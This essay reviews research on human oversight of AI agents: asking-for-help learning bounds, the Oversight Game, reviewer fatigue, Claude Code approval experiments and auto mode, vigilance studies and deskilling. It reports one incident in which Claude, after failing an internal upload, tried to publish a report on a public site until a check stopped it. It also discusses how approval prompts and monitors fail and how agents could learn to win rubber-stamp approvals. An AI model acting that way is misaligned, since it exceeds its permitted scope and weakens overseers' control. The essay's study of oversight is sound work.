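Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give rates in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They call the number of queries sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so that the share of decisions on which the agent asks approaches zero. An agent that asks about one decision in a million makes only 10 queries in 10 million decisions, but that number is linear because the share never falls. If the agent instead asks √*T* times in *T* decisions, the number is sublinear, yet it makes about 3,162 queries over the same period. A sublinear number of queries can therefore still be large, although the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

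In this model, every decision carries some chance of a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances of getting through each decision safely. The agent never observes these chances and can learn only by asking a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. The goal is to be almost as safe as the mentor.

Their first result is that, in general, any agent that makes a sublinear number of queries is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and sets the right action in each one independently, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

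For example, suppose an agent faces 1 million decisions spread over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections get no query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, so it gets about 450,000 decisions wrong. If each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through all of them safely is about 1 in 77,000.

The second result is positive, but it needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour follows some learnable pattern, so that the answer in one case limits what the answers in others can be. The agent has to know the set of patterns the mentor might be following. The second is what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

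$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Here *x* is the present situation, *x′* is an earlier one, *m* gives the mentor's action, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and *L* is a constant. In words, if two situations are similar, doing what the mentor did in one is almost as safe in the other.

Under these assumptions, an agent can make the gap between its safety and the mentor's approach zero with a sublinear number of queries. It combines the two ways of choosing questions. It asks the mentor about a random sample of decisions to learn the general pattern, much as in Christiano's scheme, and this keeps mistakes rare. It also asks before taking an action if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action, which keeps each mistake small.

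Yudkowsky's ten barrels show what the second assumption rules out. The barrel of white balls looks the same from the outside as the nine barrels of red ones, so the AI has no reason to ask. Situations can also look similar because the agent describes them badly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an agent that recorded only the size would treat two very different cases as nearly identical.

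That follow-up extends the result to agents that have to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and it improves the limit on queries. The 2024 limit grows with the number of decisions *T* roughly as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)},$$

and the 2025 limit as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. The table shows what share of 10 million decisions these formulas give. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is a guide to how the limits grow and not a forecast for a real system.

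| Features | Share asked, 2024 limit | Share asked, 2025 limit | Decisions until the 2025 share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 1.8% | 100 million |
| 2 | 20% | 6.8% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 68% | 48% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 96% | 92% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

To become self-sufficient, the agent must have asked about something close to almost every situation it might meet, and the number of such situations grows exponentially with the number of features. With one feature, the agent might become self-sufficient in a reasonable time, but with ten, a system that made 10 million decisions a day would not do so before the end of the universe.

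The table may overstate how often actual systems must ask, because the formulas are worst-case upper limits and the agent starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect that examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce queries, and a modern language model starts with an enormous amount of such knowledge. But their agent measures the similarity of situations perfectly, which no existing method does, and they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

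The mentor's quality also limits the result. An agent that imitates a careless mentor becomes about as careless as the mentor but acts faster. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

### The Oversight Game

An agent might also ask too rarely because it gains from acting alone. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this problem as a game between an AI and a person. At every step, the AI chooses whether to act by itself ("play") or defer ("ask"), and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can replace the proposed action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

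In this model, the person cannot stop an AI that does not ask. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study when an AI would defer voluntarily in settings where stopping it by force is too expensive or impossible. The model therefore poorly describes on-the-loop oversight, in which the person can override the system whenever they notice a problem.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which an AI that gains by asking less cannot harm the person by doing so. It assumes that the two players' total payoffs have the form

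$$V_{AI}=\Phi+U_{AI},\qquad V_H=\Phi+U_H.$$

Both payoffs include Φ. The AI's choices cannot affect *U*<sub>AI</sub>, and the person's choices cannot affect *U*<sub>H</sub>. If the AI gains by switching from asking to acting, the gain must therefore come from Φ, which raises the person's payoff by the same amount. The switch may also change *U*<sub>H</sub>, but under the ask-burden assumption, *U*<sub>H</sub> does not fall when the AI stops asking. A switch that benefits the AI therefore cannot leave the person worse off.

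The ask-burden assumption seems reasonable for a busy manager, but it could fail for a trainee who learns from being asked. The shared part is a much stronger assumption, since it presupposes most of the agreement between the AI and the person that the theorem is supposed to prove. Overman and Bayati treat both assumptions as specifications that designers should meet. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, because anything that helps the AI helps the person by definition.

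The analysis also covers rewards that are only nearly the same. If each player's reward may differ from the shared one by up to κ at each step, the AI's switch can lower the person's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight that each step's reward has relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.01 per step could lower the total by up to 4 points, so small disagreements can matter a lot over a long task.

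A second theorem addresses workload more directly. It assumes that both players receive the same reward, with a penalty for each unsafe action and a smaller penalty each time the AI asks or the person oversees. If the players have any way to avoid every unsafe action, they also have a way to do so with the least possible oversight, and neither player alone can reduce the penalties further without allowing unsafe actions. But, as with the definition of low impact, someone must first write a list, here of the actions that are unsafe in each situation.

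Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They trained two language models on 114 of the tasks, one acting as the AI and the other as the person, and kept the other 30 for testing. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The model acting as the person oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

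These figures show that two models can learn to coordinate when the reward signals which steps are risky, but they don't measure how well a person would do. The tasks had two or three risky points on average, so an assistant that handled 200 tasks a day would ask at least 400 to 600 questions. At 30 seconds each, a person would need between three and five hours to answer them. Even a nearly ideal policy can leave a person with a lot of work if risky steps are common.

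### A reviewer who gets tired

In nearly all these models, the quality of the person's answers does not depend on how many questions came before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead simulates a reviewer who tires. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing software or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or be blocked. An AI guard gives each action a risk score, lets those below a threshold go ahead, and escalates the rest to the reviewer.

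The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr),$$

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. From the 65th request on, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

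| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sends the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions. The guard and the reviewer together then let through 42% of the dangerous actions. If the guard escalates all 125, it makes no mistakes, but the reviewer is so tired that 57% of the dangerous actions get through. Sending fewer requests is safer up to the point where the guard's mistakes outweigh the reviewer's.

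Turan assigned a penalty of 1 point to a false alarm and 50 points to allowing an action that should be blocked. With those penalties, if the reviewer never tired, the guard should instead escalate almost everything. Under the value-of-information rule, an agent questioning a tired reviewer should count both the time the question takes and the fact that it makes later answers less reliable. An agent that assigns the same fixed penalty to every question will therefore ask too many.

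Turan assumed the fatigue curve, choosing its slope, minimum and capacities without fitting them to measurements of real reviewers, and says the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The model also generously assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. The high percentages partly reflect a weak guard and a deliberately difficult set of actions, so the useful finding is that the best escalation rate can be below 100%, rather than the specific figure of 64%.

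Another problem is that the labels depend on who the reviewer is. Turan had a language model judge the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers. Agreement between the roles was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judged 87 of the actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as the cautious one. This problem doesn't arise in the work of Plaut and colleagues, where the mentor's policy never changes, but it does in a company with several reviewers on rotating shifts.

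The simulation also includes only one reviewer, who never takes a break. By Turan's formula, five fresh reviewers who each had a capacity of 25 and took 25 requests would catch every dangerous action, even if the agent escalated everything. In this model, the number of requests per reviewer limits oversight, and a company could reduce that number by hiring more people.

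## Controlled experiments on people who review machine decisions

Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and misses more as requests accumulate. Experiments on real people also show a decline, but the participants were far from perfect even at the start.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can wait for the user's approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people give that approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it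 did no damage. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reads each proposed command and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both blocked, how many only the testers or only the check blocked, and how many neither blocked.

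| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the check would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

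The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. But approval fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept blocking at their early rate, they would still have approved about 874 of the dangerous commands instead of 910. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either. Anthropic does not say that it placed the dangerous commands at random, and testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner.

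The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose files are at risk. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether every tester would miss about six out of seven such commands, or whether one careful tester in seven would catch nearly all of them while the others missed most. The difference would matter a lot to a company choosing its reviewers.

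Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result when announcing that the check would become the default for most users. It does not say how it chose the commands. If they resembled the ones the check was built to stop, the result would overstate how well the check works. The gap is so large that these doubts affect the exact figures more than the direction of the result.

A more serious omission is the testers' false alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they blocked. Someone who rejected one prompt in seven at random would also stop about 14% of dangerous commands. The testers probably did better than chance, since Claude Code users reject only about 3% of prompts in ordinary use, but those users are different people doing different work. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the check in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored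 100%.

### A simulated day with an everyday assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both kinds of error. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email and travel tasks. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

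One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions a model had escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
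| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Approve what a model escalates | 44 | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Write rules first | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who had to approve or reject each action spent about eight seconds on each one. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, which means a false alarm rate of about 6%, so they were clearly telling necessary actions from unnecessary ones. Allowing some of the unnecessary actions may not have been a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

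Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people more careful, but a two-minute session is too short to test fatigue. Setting rules worked worse than either alternative, mainly because people did not decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. The strictest participants had chosen "never" and so saw no prompts, which left more lenient people to answer them. This cannot fully explain the result, because the rules group blocked the least overreach even when automatic blocks are counted. Yan also added participants to this group alone after the initial random assignment. All three groups felt highly in control.

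People blocked 60% of the overreach in this experiment and 14% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. The assistant's actions came with plain-language descriptions, while a shell command can be hard to read. The participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. The experiments also differed in how often something was wrong, which is the difference psychologists have studied longest. Overreach made up 39% of the assistant's actions, whereas each tester met one dangerous command in a session that could contain more than 50 prompts.

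### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more signals from German submarines as each flight went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In Mackworth's clock test, as Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or 1% of its movements. Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of the two-hour session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on later work, reports an initial drop of about 10% and notes that many other experiments have found the same pattern. In most of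 them, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message encouraging people to try harder also improved it sharply, but telling them in advance when to expect more signals did not. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of such research. It counts the call as an interruption, and reports that Mackworth also found feedback on performance helpful, while merely urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

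People who report fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them, or may want more evidence before they speak up. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It measures a person's ability to tell signals from everything else by

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where *H* is the share of signals that the person reports, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The table shows three reviewers with the same ability, a *d′* of 2, who differ only in how readily they object.

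| Readiness to object | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 84% | 16% |
| Medium | 50% | 2.3% |
| Low | 16% | 0.1% |

A reviewer who blocks 16% of dangerous actions may therefore be quite good at recognising them but extremely reluctant to block them. If Anthropic's testers had a false alarm rate of 3%, their *d′* would be about 0.8, and at a rate of 13.6% it would be zero. A reluctant reviewer needs a reason to object more often, but one who cannot recognise the danger needs better information or a different job.

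Klein and Feltmate describe an argument, ongoing since the 1960s, over why people on long watches report fewer signals. Some early experiments found that people became more reluctant to report signals, and others found a real loss of ability to detect them. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while, which lowers both correct reports and false alarms and is hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of the other two. Early researchers suspected that the loss of ability appears mainly when events come quickly. If so, an agent that requests approval every few seconds is particularly likely to reduce its reviewer's ability to detect problems.

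The skips in Mackworth's test vanished at once, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Searching X-ray images is more like answering a prompt, because the searcher decides when to move on. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

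People are even more likely to miss rarer targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If a good agent's destructive actions are rarer than that, its users may miss an even larger share of them than Anthropic's testers did.

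Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often knew a target was present but had already pressed the wrong button, and caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. An undo button might therefore help people reverse approvals they immediately regret. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that the chance to correct an answer did not help in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most misses to attention drifting from the task.

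These experiments measure whether people notice things they can recognise. But someone reviewing an AI agent's commands may read a dangerous one attentively and still not understand it, so rest and undo buttons can solve only part of the problem.

### When people rely on the machine they are checking

People also make mistakes because a machine has already given an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

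*Automation*, an experiment on decision aids, compared people with and without an aid on the same events. People with the aid overlooked problems that it failed to report, and the comparison showed that the aid was responsible rather than general complacency. But they did modestly better on the events that the aid handled correctly. Whether such an aid is worthwhile depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its failures are.

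In one medical study, clinicians gained much more from AI help than they lost by trusting it too much. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes the experiment, in which 40 clinicians checked knee scans for torn ligaments. With AI help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than 2% of all readings, to automation bias.

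A user who approves a harmful request from an agent makes an error of commission. If the agent does something harmful without requesting approval, and the user misses it because they assumed the agent would ask, that is an error of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from a machine, but no better at noticing problems it had not reported. Two-person crews made as many errors of each kind as people working alone.

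This is a problem for any system that escalates only a few actions. People have less to review, but they also learn to assume that anything not escalated is fine. In Yan's experiment, the model happened to escalate every case of overreach, so participants never had to notice one themselves.

Telling people that they are responsible, for example by putting their name on an approval form, does not seem to fix this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights with faulty automation, and holding the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

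### Radiologists who share the work with AI

A large randomised trial in breast screening found that radiologists can do better work in less time with help from AI, even though screening has most of the features that make people miss things. Cancers are rare, with three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and radiologists look at one normal image after another.

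*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, AI software estimated each woman's risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it assigned examinations with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

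Most of the saving comes from skipping second readings. If the software sent 100 of 1,000 examinations to two radiologists and the other 900 to one, the radiologists would do 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The trial's interim results showed 44% less reading work.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, so the miss rate fell by about a quarter. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. False alarms were equal, so the radiologists with AI were not finding more cancers merely by calling more women back.

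This trial is much better evidence than either agent experiment. Gommers and colleagues studied real patients and working professionals, measured both kinds of error, and waited two years to learn which cancers screening had missed. The trial shows that people can do useful work on rare cases when a machine sorts those cases first. It cannot show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the help in finding suspicious areas, because the AI did both for every woman in the AI group.

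At least one person also read every case in the trial, so removing the second reader from low-risk examinations was a much smaller step than removing the only reviewer of an agent's actions would be. Training can also lead an agent to produce requests that people approve, whereas tumours do not change in response to what radiologists overlook.

In some settings, AI help has made radiologists miss cancers that they had previously found. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a laboratory study with 758 examinations, 379 of which showed cancer. Without AI, the radiologists found 307 of the cancers and raised 124 false alarms. With AI, they found 284 and raised 53 false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall.

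The same study also shows how rarity affects judgement. When radiologists first read these examinations in routine screening, where cancer is rare, they found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the laboratory, where half the cases were cancer, radiologists reading the same images without AI found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. They were far more likely to flag an image when they had reason to expect cancer.

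### Whether overseeing AI erodes the skill it needs

A tired radiologist can recover with a short break, but Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who rely on AI gradually lose the knowledge and judgement they need to supervise it, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them.

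They add that the agent may make this worse if developers train it on users' approvals. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to write more of them. The next user then has less to examine, and the approvals become even less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewards approval instead of good decisions.

This position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence includes an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI, a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a chatbot, and developers' own accounts of losing familiarity with their code. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible, but most of it concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people whose job is to check its output. The brain-activity study seems particularly indirect as evidence about reviewers.

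The decline among Anthropic's testers also does not settle whether reviewers lose skill. It happened within a single session, and Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest, which they would not have done if they had lost a skill. The mammography trial found no harm, but its radiologists still read every woman's images and so kept practising. None of the experimenters took the AI away after a year to test what people could still do without it.

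Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents act, whereas search engines return pages for a person to judge, and that agents are improving faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. The 17% early in Anthropic's sessions is more worrying, because those testers had professional experience and were not yet tired.

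Some researchers argue that better explanations and logs will not solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no log helps someone who is too tired to read it. They also argue that better-aligned AI will not make oversight unnecessary, partly because no one has built such a system and partly because the human ratings developers use to align AI have the same weaknesses as human approvals.

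They do not answer the objection that Anthropic's experiment raises most directly, that another machine may be the better reviewer. Their proposals include automated checks, but only for things that do not require judgement. Recognising a dangerous command often seems to require judgement, yet the automated check in the experiment caught six times as many as the people did.

Of the proposed remedies, planted errors are supported by the most experiments. An employer inserts known mistakes among the real cases and orders a break or retraining if the reviewer misses them. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of travellers' bags.

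Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding images that always contain a target helps people find rare targets. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 real images, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T, and gave feedback after each, the students found more of the real Ts, and their false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%. But when students searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the extra images contained the same letter as the real ones. Planting one kind of error, such as a deleted folder, may therefore help people who review AI agents notice that kind, but do little to help them notice a kind of attack that was never planted.

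In other experiments, planted targets mostly made people report a target more often. Chen and Howe removed the second reader from a simulated screening task and used the time for images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With realistic imitation tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they showed no convincing gain in their ability to tell images with tumours from those without. In a simpler letter search, the planted images increased the time people took to decide that an image was clear from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. The extra time may be worthwhile for a reviewer who currently objects to almost nothing, but this method does not relieve a shortage of reviewers.

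Becker and colleagues list several other simple remedies that did not make people better at finding rare targets, including forcing a delay before they answered and using an eye tracker to show them the parts of an image they had not looked at. Adding a second reader had mixed results. The failure of forced delays suggests that approval windows that merely make the user wait five seconds before clicking "yes" may not help either.

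In batch review, an agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues report no measurement of how many more errors people catch this way. Batch review should reduce interruptions and let a reviewer see how related actions fit together. But because the review comes after the work, it suits changes to a draft much better than payments or deletions. A harmful change is also easier to miss in a large batch.

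Software can help reviewers find the important parts of such a batch. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a tool that organises an agent's record by what the agent did and links each action, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis, to the evidence. The tool helped most of the eight AI models they tested identify decisions that deserved a user's attention. They illustrate its use with five research tasks, but their main experiments did not measure whether people catch more mistakes with it.

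Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between working with and without AI. The experiments on breaks give some support for rotation as a way to restore attention, although switching tasks is not the same as resting. Regular work without AI addresses a loss of skill most directly, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure whether it preserves the ability to oversee an agent. To test this, researchers would have to follow reviewers for months, have some of them regularly do the work by hand, and then compare how well each group caught the agent's mistakes.

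## What deployed systems show about approval and review

Unlike participants in an experiment, who have to answer whatever the experimenters ask, people who use a real product can often turn off its requests for approval. Many Claude Code users do so, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

Other users turn off only some of the permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules are very broad. Of all command-line users, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete a folder just as easily.

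### Prompts and plans

Users approve 97% of the prompts they see. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither rate proves that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. Users reject more than that, presumably because they often want the agent to do something different. Better evidence of carelessness comes from the experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

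Answering approval prompts takes little time in total. Anthropic says users can face hundreds of security decisions a day. At eight seconds each, the average in Yan's experiment, 200 prompts would take less than half an hour. That is a small share of the time users spend with the tool, which Anthropic's economic research puts at an average of 20 hours a week. The interruptions are probably a bigger burden than the time spent answering, and a user who is away at lunch can hold up an hour of work by leaving a prompt unanswered.

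Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. Both rates come from users of the same product and agent, so how much work each approval covers may matter more than whether a reviewer is present.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move customer records to a new database, and the job takes one plan and 60 commands. Reviewing each command for five seconds takes five minutes, and the one that deletes the old database looks like routine cleanup among the others. In the same five minutes, the developer could read the plan properly and notice that it deletes the old database before anyone has checked the new one.

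The gap has other possible explanations. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, since no work has started, and a rejection may mean only "use a different library". The 39% is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch the dangerous ones, because Anthropic does not report how many dangerous plans users approved.

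A plan also cannot include actions the agent has not yet considered. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. A user who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect this. Reviewing plans can therefore replace many approvals of single commands, but not all.

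### The change of default

That automatic check is part of what Anthropic calls auto mode. Anthropic describes how it sorts the agent's actions:

1. Reading and searching files go ahead without a check, because they change nothing.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control lets the user inspect and undo them later.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, goes to a model that allows or blocks it.

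When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer way to do the job. A person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent has no way to reach a person, the program stops.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would, the following week, extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it. Large organisations at first had to opt in, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before changing this requirement.

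The designers of auto mode found that people could not keep up and took them out of most decisions, which looks like what the original objection predicted. But many users were already reviewing little. Auto mode sets aside the broad rules that let any Python program run, so people who had written such rules got more checking than before. Anyone who had been reading every prompt got less, and Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backwards for them. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

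There was also a commercial reason for auto mode. Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise customers that adopted it, users of auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Some of this difference may be because busier developers were quicker to turn it on.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

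These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged the same share in both modes, auto mode would look much better. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, auto mode would look slightly worse, with 72 flagged sessions involving serious harm per 100,000 sessions, compared with 63 in manual mode.

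The users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or used it for safer work. Session length could bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because agents in auto mode tend to run longer and so have more chances to do damage. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

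"Manually approved" is also a generous description. Almost half of command-line users had rules that let some commands run without asking, so a harmful command in a manual session may never have produced a prompt. Anthropic does not say how many of the harmful actions a person had seen. That omission makes it hard to judge human reviewers, who cannot catch commands they are never shown, though it hardly matters for judging the product as people use it.

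The model that grades the record afterwards may misjudge what the user wanted, and it is unclear whether clicking "approve" counted as asking for the action. If the grader shares blind spots with the model that does the checking, it will also miss some of the harm that the check let through. The result agrees with the experiment on paid testers, so auto mode is probably safer than the way most people handle prompts, but the two percentages don't show that it is 2.6 times as safe.

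### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that users were moving away from manual approval before the default changed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Over the same period, people interrupted the agent more often. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, this would be a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

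This seems broadly right, although individuals may change less than the curves suggest. The curves cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start, and they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

An interruption is not necessarily a safety measure. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic does not list spotting something dangerous among the main reasons. The rising rate of interruptions shows that experienced users pay attention, but a dangerous command can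 finish before even an attentive user interrupts it.

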